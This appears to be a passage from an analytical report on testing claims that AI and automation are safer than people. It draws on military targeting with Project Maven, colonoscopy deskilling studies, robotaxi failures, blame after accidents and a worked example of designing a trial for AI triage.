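The US military's early use of Maven in Somalia is one of the few cases with counts from before and after the system came into use. The Pentagon started Project Maven to detect people and vehicles in drone video, and introduced it in Somalia in December 2017. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) compared the strikes that the monitoring group Airwars had recorded there. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for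 deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had been as deadly after December 2017 as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike. Even if Maven had made each strike 25 percent less deadly than before, about 45 civilians would have died, well above the 25 killed before. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep the total from rising.

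These numbers do not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. That loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is also small enough to be chance. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Bot Mutiny quotes the investigation's verdict that drawing significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". Still, the data undercut any claim that Maven visibly reduced harm in Somalia.

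Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends were in the vehicle on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

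If Barakat's account is right, the software worked correctly, because there was a vehicle. Detecting objects more reliably than people do is useful, but it does not show who is inside a vehicle. An army that acts on every detection will attack objects its staff would previously have overlooked, including harmless ones.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after protests, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. Palantir then took over much of the work. Its Maven Smart System now combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the system a permanent programme across the military.

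The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, or more than 40 an hour. The total reached 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

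One of the first day's strikes hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts it at 168 or more. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a highly accurate cruise missile. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

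The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but US officials have described it to reporters. A summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), lists outdated images, flawed intelligence and overreliance on AI among the causes. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

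Each side of this arrangement could treat the other as the safeguard. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS when it counted on pilots to catch a malfunction. Palantir's civilian-site check would have caught the school only if the school had been on one of the lists it searched.

AI's exact role in the strike remains unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Both could be true. If a person approved the strike based on an old label marking the site as military, the approval met the formal requirement but didn't protect anyone.

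Minab also doesn't show that AI makes worse mistakes than people. In 2017, a US strike on suspected Islamic State snipers brought down a building where civilians were sheltering and killed 105 of them, by the US military's count. Old intelligence could also have misled analysts working by hand, but they would have worked through far fewer targets in a day and had more time to look at a recent photograph.

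### The data nobody publishes

Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer on a UN advisory body on AI, argues in a critique on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that even a low error rate would put thousands of civilians at risk when software produces targets at unprecedented speed. She expects automation bias to grow with the pace, until an operator is merely pressing a button. She objects that software will never be perfect, but Heller's reply is that soldiers are not perfect either. Her scenarios, such as software learning to treat every ambulance as a target, are also hypothetical.

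Her point about evidence is harder to answer. Armies often withhold the details of their systems, including the training data, on security grounds, so nobody outside can check an advertised success rate. The rate may also change as a system takes in new data. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, also writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”* that neither the US Defense Department nor allied militaries publish what outsiders would need to assess the validity of software that predicts threats. As a warning, she cites an investigation of predictive policing that found fewer than 1 percent of predictions matched reported crimes. Predicting where a burglary will happen is a different task from identifying a militant, but the police software could at least be tested this way.

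Lawyers disagree about how to judge these systems. Some critics, cited in Opinio Juris, have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", arguing that its efficiency served a policy of mass killing. In their view, the policy is the crime, and a more accurate list would not excuse it. A standing allowance of 15 or 20 deaths per junior fighter is also hard to reconcile with the law's proportionality rule, which requires weighing each attack separately.

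A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only proposes targets. In November 2026, countries were deciding at a UN conference whether to begin negotiating one. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition they were using covers systems that both select and strike a target, so Maven would fall outside it. Viveros Álvarez wants governments to put target-proposing software through the same legal review as new weapons.

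The United States had been building a way to collect the missing data. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce and record civilian harm. It included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central database of incidents, and "red teams" to look for mistaken identifications before a strike. In May 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives (DoD Inspector General, 2026). Slow hiring and weak oversight had delayed the work before the Trump administration took office. After officials proposed scaling the programme back in February 2025, the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors.

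The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the center went from 40 staff to nine in 2025, and Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The remaining staff developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilians around a target by 97 percent in an Army exercise. A defence official said that a related tool, built on Maven, gave civilians better protection. Advocates hope AI will be used in these ways, but the exercise did not show whether the faster assessments were right.

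Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, found that none of the heads of the major commands chose to abolish the civilian protection programme when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked them about it in early 2025. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Under Secretary for Policy has rejected the Inspector General's call for a plan to ensure the department complies with the law on civilian casualties.

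The United States still discloses more than most countries. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) shows that all the acknowledged deaths occurred in three incidents in Yemen. Airwars had counted at least 224 deaths there, in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon's report does not cover the war in Iran.

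Central Command's chief said in May that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties in Iran, after 13,629 munitions had been used there. An army that investigates one incident can find at most one mistake, so the very low error rate these figures would give, 0.007 percent, would be meaningless. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly hurt or killed. In August the Defense Department was considering restoring part of the programme.

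## What the cases share, and the risks their comparisons leave out

Armies keep their targeting records secret, while anyone can download Waymo's crash record. The other cases fall between these extremes. In the table, semicolons separate claims that share a row.

| Case | Role removed or reduced | Baseline | Measure | Who held the data | Did the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crews | Flight engineer (1981); second pilot during the cruise (2025) | Three-person crews; two-person crews | Accidents per departure; simulator tests | Public investigators; manufacturers, in part | Largely; not shown |
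| Aircraft systems that overrule crews | Last word of controllers (TCAS); of pilots (Auto GCAS); of pilots (MCAS) | Flights without TCAS; without Auto GCAS; pilots assumed to react at once | Simulated near-collisions; aircraft saved; a hazard rating | Aviation bodies; US Air Force; Boeing | Yes; yes; no |
| Official driving figures | Driver, in argument only | None (94 percent); the same cars before Autosteer (40 percent) | Critical reasons; airbag crashes per mile | NHTSA; Tesla and NHTSA | No; no |
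| Waymo | Driver | Average drivers in the same areas | Crashes per mile | Waymo, which publishes them | Yes on surface streets, but too early to tell for deaths |
| AI and doctors | Second radiologist; diagnosing doctor, in argument only | Two radiologists; generalists working alone | Cancers missed; written cases solved | University researchers; Microsoft | Yes, within a margin; only in simulation |
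| Utah renewals | Doctor's approval, in phase three | Doctors judging the same requests | Agreement with doctors | Doctronic and the state | Not shown |
| Autonomous weapons | Soldier's decision to fire | Soldiers as they behave in war | None yet | Armed forces | Untested |
| AI target lists | Analyst's choice of target | Analysts working by hand | Share of the list judged correct | Armed forces | Not shown |

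The claims that held up mostly compared people and machines doing the same work, and they counted the harm itself or a close proxy. Few of the others turned out to be false. NHTSA's 40 percent figure and Boeing's assumption about pilots failed under outside scrutiny, and people had misunderstood what the 94 percent figure measured. Utah and the armed forces have not produced the evidence needed to confirm or refute their claims.

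Outside access to the data mattered more than ownership. Waymo holds its own records, and insurance researchers who analysed its crashes by a different method also found a large reduction. The 40 percent figure came from a government regulator, which released the data only after a lawsuit. Auto GCAS is an exception. The Air Force publishes little more than a tally of saves, but the claim is still convincing because an unconscious pilot cannot fly the plane.

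In most of the cases where the safety claim held up, people kept part of the job. Two pilots still fly the airliner, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, and pilots still decide whether to follow a TCAS order. Only Waymo removed the last person from the vehicle for whole journeys, and it keeps staff on call to help its cars. The evidence is therefore much better for removing one person out of several than for removing the last one.

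Even a sound comparison of error rates omits who took the blame for an accident and what people refused to do. Its human error rate comes from before the machine was introduced and averages good days with bad ones.

### Skill loss

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, is the classic account of how automation wears down skill. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

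Skills fade without practice, and fine timing suffers most, so experienced operators who have spent years watching a screen may no longer be good at running the plant by hand. They take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

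Watching the machine is no easier. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If the plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person checking those decisions has, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task". The problem can go unnoticed for years because the first generation of supervisors learned the work by hand.

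Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training. She gave reasons to expect operators' skills to fade, but did not say how much or how fast.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tried to measure the loss of skill. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average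 of 27.6 years' experience. For each period, the researchers calculated the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

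The doctors' unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that began after the software arrived would have compared only the last two rows and shown a gain of 2.9 points from the software. But detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' earlier unaided rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. If they are right, using a machine can make people perform worse without it, which makes the machine look better by comparison.

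Critics doubted that the software caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. The caseload grew because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list and may have changed the mix of patients.

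The study's own figures add to the doubt. Most of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two clinics that started highest, which would also happen if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

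Later studies have found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was significant. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days while the Norwegians had stopped.

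But the doctors in a Japanese study also alternated between working with and without computer aid. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) tracked detection over three years and found no decline in unaided work. The study was not randomised, and the doctors may have improved over time for other reasons. Budzyń and colleagues have since fairly described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

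Randomised experiments show a short-term effect more clearly, though on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, then removed the assistant without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for those who had not. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 percent. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

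A person can also keep a skill and not use it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms of automation bias: doing nothing because the machine gave no warning, and following the machine when it is wrong. Knowing the technology well does not prevent this bias. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and admitted in an email that he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

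### Common-mode failure

An average doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing on any given day, and that their crashes are independent. They will average one crash a day, and ten or more will crash on the same day about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose that 1,000 identical driverless cars share a fault that a rare condition triggers once in 1,000 days, and that they never crash otherwise. They also average one crash a day, but all 1,000 cars crash on the same day.

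The fleet's early record would be misleading too. There is a 61 percent chance that the fault won't appear in the first 500 days, which would leave a clean record of 500,000 car-days. If each car-day counted as a separate trial, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 1 in 167,000, when the true average is 1 in 1,000. But because all the cars share the fault, each day is one trial, and 500 clean days rule out only a fault that strikes more often than about once in 167 days.

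Real faults are less extreme, because cars on different streets seldom meet the same condition at the same moment. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis, nearly its whole US fleet, after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Every recalled car had the fault, according to NHTSA (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026), but it showed only in those that reached a construction zone.

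Sometimes many vehicles fail at once. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in heavy traffic, and passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes. Oddity Central's *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (2026) attributes the number of cars to the city's traffic police. A shared condition, such as a traffic jam, can have a similar effect without any software fault. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) describes Waymos that ran out of power in holiday gridlock and blocked the road for hours.

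As Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting new conditions they aren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Driving another million miles on familiar streets would reveal few of these problems.

### Blame

The UK Post Office's faulty accounting system combined a common-mode failure with automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, it led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong. A count of the system's errors would have left out most of this harm, which came from the decision to hold the sub-postmasters responsible.

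Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this kind of misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get in because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there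 was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

A *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission described problems throughout the system but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

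Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public held them responsible for far more than they controlled. She chose famous accidents, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. They do show how an organisation may benefit from keeping a person in nominal charge of a machine, because someone who has 20 seconds to approve a decision adds little safety but can still take the blame for it.

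### Lost discretion

Comparisons of error rates usually count departures from the rules as mistakes or leave them out. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that complex systems work partly because people depart from the plan. They describe operating-room teams who received new equipment for monitoring heart-bypass patients. Before every operation, the teams had to relabel channels and rearrange the display so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite studies in which breaking a rule was safer than following it, particularly in unusual situations, but they do not estimate how often such departures help or harm. Departures can be harmful, as at Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew flew against a TCAS order and 71 people died.

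Refusal matters most when the order is wrong. Accident statistics don't include Houston Cantwell's decision not to bomb buildings he could lawfully have attacked. People can also report what they see. The public knows about Lavender because six officers talked to a journalist. In March 1968 Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing at My Lai, and then reported the massacre to his superiors.

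When an order takes many people to carry out, each of them has a chance to object. Suppose a criminal order requires 20 soldiers, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. If software lets two people do the same work, that chance falls to about 10 percent. If the software also made fewer targeting errors than the soldiers, a comparison of errors would show only an improvement.

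Engineers could program a machine to refuse unlawful orders, and Arkin hoped that robots would report soldiers' abuses. But whoever controls the software can remove such a rule just by changing the code.

### The same faults in people

Advocates of automation can reply that people have all of these faults too. People fail together when they share equipment, training or orders. B-17 pilots kept confusing the same two switches, and Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. At My Lai, soldiers killed hundreds of civilians, and Thompson was the exception. People also hide their errors. After Three Mile Island, the plant's managers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concealed the extent of the damage. And people abuse their discretion. In 2006, one in ten US troops admitted mistreating noncombatants.

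These costs do belong on both sides of the comparison, but the reply works better for some risks than for others. Humans and AI are both subject to common-mode failure, but to different degrees. Human errors cluster among people who share the same conditions, while a bad update can reach every car overnight. A correction can spread just as quickly if someone notices the fault and the correction works. Waymo recalled its cars over problems in construction zones in June 2026, but on 5 November three of them drove into another freeway closure.

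The point about concealment does not support removing operators, because removing them takes away a witness and leaves in place the people with the most to hide. Managers and regulators hid the damage at Three Mile Island, and they would still have been there if the control room had been empty. Cruise's incomplete account of the dragging in San Francisco concerned a driverless car.

Bainbridge's argument applies mainly where a person remains as the backup. If a machine never needs one, the loss of manual skill matters less, so her argument is stronger against partial automation than against full automation. Sparrow and Howard drew a similar conclusion about cars, arguing that the safest design would require nothing from the people inside. But someone still has to be able to tell whether the machine is working. If no doctor could find adenomas unaided, a hospital could not check the software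 against a doctor's judgment.

The effect of soldiers' discretion depends a great deal on who gives the orders. When commanders are careful and lawful, letting soldiers act on their own may mainly add abuses, but it may be civilians' only protection when a commander orders a massacre. A government cannot use an average over past wars to predict which kind of commander it will have next.

### Which risks can be measured

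Skill loss is the easiest of these risks to measure. In a letter printed under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that hospitals separately audit the work doctors do with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the software off. They think what Budzyń and colleagues saw was partly "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because the machine does it reliably, and attend to something else. That would be harmless unless the doctors had to do the task unaided again. A randomised trial in which the same doctors worked for periods with and without AI would help distinguish this from a real loss of skill.

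Common-mode failure is only partly measurable. A regulator can count how many machines fail together and can require companies to install updates on a few machines first, but a clean record is weak evidence against a fault that has not yet appeared. A thousand crashes in one day would overwhelm a city's hospitals, while the same number spread over 1,000 days would not. Even if the hospitals could cope, some people would accept more casualties on average to avoid such a day, which is a value judgment rather than a mistake in arithmetic.

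Researchers could count who faces charges, loses a licence or pays damages after accidents with automated systems, and compare that with who could have prevented the accidents. Deciding who should be held responsible for a machine is up to legislatures and courts. Utah has already made one such decision by promising not to discipline the doctors named on AI renewals.

Human discretion is the hardest of these to measure. A hospital can record how often its staff overrule the software and what then happens to the patients, but nobody can count how often people would refuse orders that have not been given yet. Even if the machines made no errors, legislators would still have to answer the political question of how many people a government should have to persuade before it can use force.

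## How to test a comparative-safety claim

A regulator, hospital or ministry usually encounters a comparative-safety claim in a sales pitch or policy proposal, with the figures already chosen. It can test the claim in eight steps. It should choose the baseline and the harm to count before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick ones that make the AI look safer.

| Step | What to settle | Sign that someone skipped it |
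|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Who decides now, who would decide afterwards, and who could still stop it | The proposal names a product but nobody whose job would change |
| 2. Baseline | Today's staff, the same staff aided by the machine, and the machine alone | The only comparison is human against machine |
| 3. Harm and exposure | Which harm counts, how serious it is, and what to divide it by | The measure is agreement with experts, or it changes between documents |
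| 4. Operating conditions | The places, hours and kinds of case the machine will meet | One average from somebody else's site |
| 5. Amount of data | How many cases the test needs, worked out in advance | Percentages without counts, or "no incidents so far" |
| 6. Raw data | Who outside the supplier will analyse every record | The supplier offers a summary and calls the rest confidential |
| 7. Harm moved elsewhere | Changes in volume, and effects on other people and departments | Every figure is a rate and none is a total |
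| 8. Limits and a way back | The number that stops the project, who watches for it, and how people resume the work | Nobody can name that number |

### AI triage in an emergency department

Suppose that nurses at one hospital triage 1,000 arriving patients a week, sorting them by how urgently they need care, and rate 10 of them as less urgent than they are. A supplier tells the hospital that AI triage would cut these errors to 7 per 1,000.

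"AI triage" could mean that the software suggests a category and a nurse sets it, that the software sets it and a nurse can change it, or that the software sets it and nobody reviews it. The hospital needs to know which arrangement produced the 7 and which one it is buying. If nurses corrected the software during the supplier's test, the 7 reflects their combined performance and doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

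The hospital could also keep its nurses and add the software. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing an AI by itself misjudges how safe it is when used alongside a person. If a laboratory researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI spots 70 percent, together they miss only 6 percent (0.20 × 0.30), provided their misses are unrelated. In triage, the nurse and the software may miss the same patients, such as a man whose heart attack feels like indigestion.

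If the nurses' 10 errors and the software's 7 per 1,000 patients were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same patient only about once in 14,000. If they instead share 5 errors per 1,000, they disagree about 7 patients. A senior nurse who settled all 7 correctly would leave 5 errors, while one who always sided with the software would leave 7, the same as the software alone. Radpour accepts that people who defer to an AI lose this benefit, but treats false alarms as a minor problem. They matter more in triage, because a patient wrongly rated urgent goes ahead of someone else.

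A triage error is also only a proxy for injury. If 2 of the nurses' 10 errors lead to serious harm and 3 of the software's 7 do, errors fall by 30 percent but serious harm rises by half. The hospital might instead count patients whose urgency was rated too low and who then died or needed intensive care within three days. It should divide that count by the number of patients who arrived, including those the software could not rate. Reviewers should not know whether a nurse or the software set each category.

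The nurses' rate of 10 errors per 1,000 was measured at this hospital, but the software's rate of 7 comes from a test somewhere else. Suppose 90 percent of patients in that test had simple complaints, on which the software made 6 errors per 1,000, and 10 percent had complex ones, on which it made 16, for an average of 7. If 40 percent of this hospital's patients have complex complaints, the same software will make 10 errors per 1,000 here, the same as the nurses.

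### How many patients the test needs

The way to find out is to assign patients at random to nurses or to the software. The number needed in each group depends on the two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.010 and 0.007, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.00695) ÷ 0.000009, or about 14,700 patients per group. At 1,000 patients a week, the hospital would need about 29 weeks to fill both groups. If it switched the software on and off by the week instead of assigning each patient separately, it would need more patients, because those in the same week share staff and outbreaks.

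A small pilot would provide little evidence. With 1,000 patients per group, software with the same error rate as the nurses would still make at least three fewer errors than they did in more than a quarter of pilots. Software that cut the error rate from 10 to 7 per 1,000 patients would make more errors than the nurses in about one pilot in five.

Rarer harms take longer to measure. To detect a 30 percent fall in serious harm, from 2 per 1,000 to 1.4, the hospital would need about 74,000 patients per group, or nearly three years of arrivals. It could instead rely on triage errors and have doctors grade the severity of each, but it should make that choice openly and before the trial starts.

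The purchase contract should give the hospital a right to the raw data. An independent analyst needs one row per patient, with the software version, the category from each source and what happened afterwards. NHTSA's figure for Tesla was wrong because many cars had no mileage on record, and a triage study can be wrong for the same reason if patients without a rating drop out of the file. The legal minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU law, shows that suppliers of high-risk systems generally have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A supplier that kept them for only six months could delete the first patients' logs before a 29-week trial had finished.

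### When fewer errors per patient means more errors

Suppose the software passes the trial and works so quickly that the hospital takes 2,000 patients a week instead of 1,000. At 7 errors per 1,000 patients, the software makes 14 errors a week, where the nurses made 10. The total has risen by 40 percent even though the error rate has fallen by 30 percent. The total exceeds the nurses' 10 once patient numbers rise by more than about 43 percent (10 ÷ 7 = 1.43).

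Whether the increase in errors is bad depends on where the other 1,000 patients came from. If nurses at a neighbouring hospital used to triage them with the same error rate, the two hospitals together made 20 errors a week and now make 14. If the patients had minor complaints and would have stayed at home, the 4 extra errors are new. The hospital needs figures for the whole district to tell these cases apart. It should also check whether patients now wait longer to see a doctor after triage, since faster triage does not increase the number of doctors.

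Finally, the hospital needs to set a weekly error count above which it will stop the project. With 14 errors expected each week, chance alone would push the count above 25 only about once in seven years. If a faulty update doubled the error rate, the count would pass 25 in about two weeks out of three. This alarm depends on staff promptly comparing each patient's category with what happened to them.

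The hospital can return to human triage only if its nurses can still do it. It could send one patient in ten, chosen at random, to a nurse working without the software. The nurses would then practise on 200 of the hospital's 2,000 weekly patients. The hospital could also keep comparing the software with human triage, and after about 11 months it would have enough patients to repeat the original test.

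### Reporting checklists

RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) is a 2024 checklist for crash comparisons, which often go wrong. IIHS researchers wrote it with Waymo staff, academics and insurers. Its 15 recommendations cover the quality of the comparison, openness about data and methods, and care in interpreting the result.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues published a checklist in 2025 for tests that compare people with AI models, and used it to review 115 human baselines. They concluded that many studies were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. A reader can start with the questions in this table, which are based on problems that arose with Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Microsoft.

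| What to report | Crash comparison | Human baseline for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Which drivers and vehicles, and in which years and areas | How many people, their qualifications, and how researchers recruited and paid them |
| Amount of activity | Miles by type of road, with and without a person at the wheel | Number of cases, and whether people and the AI had the same ones |
| Conditions | Software version, hours, weather and excluded roads | Time limits, reference works, practice, and the AI's version and budget |
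| Counting | The same threshold for a crash on both sides, and any allowance for unreported ones | Who graded the answers, and whether they knew which came from the AI |
| Uncertainty | Counts and ranges for every crash type, including any where the machine did worse | The spread between individuals as well as their average |
| Interests | Who supplied the mileage, who paid and what is missing | Who chose the cases, who paid and which results the researchers dropped |

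A hospital that runs a randomised trial can use CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting trials. Researchers who follow it state which version of the software they used, how staff worked with it and what kinds of mistake it made.

### What the law compares machines with

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher safety standard than average human driving. It requires ministers to publish principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The second aim covers total harm as well as the rate of harm, so a fleet that drove carefully but added a lot of traffic could meet the first aim and fail the second.

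The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, contains the draft principles. The department expects roads to become safer if automated vehicles match careful drivers rather than average ones. One draft principle requires that human data used for comparison come from similar places and from sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers. Waymo has been unable to calculate a crash rate for this demanding baseline.

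The Department for Transport avoids this difficulty by judging behaviour instead of crash rates. It rejected a numerical target because early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, police collision records are unreliable in some regions, and crash figures become available only after ministers have authorised the vehicle. Examiners would instead look at, for example, how the vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The Department infers that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible, but behaviour is only a proxy for safety, and the inference can be tested only against the yearly fleet reports required by the Act.

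The new UN rules use almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". A UN vehicle forum adopted them in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and monitoring after launch. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the main regulation is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

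Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it defines the competent and careful driver, with no method presumed better than another. This allows for different technologies, but it also lets the company that benefits from the baseline choose it. Auditors therefore have to examine that choice closely, especially as, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the company's own safety case and later monitoring.

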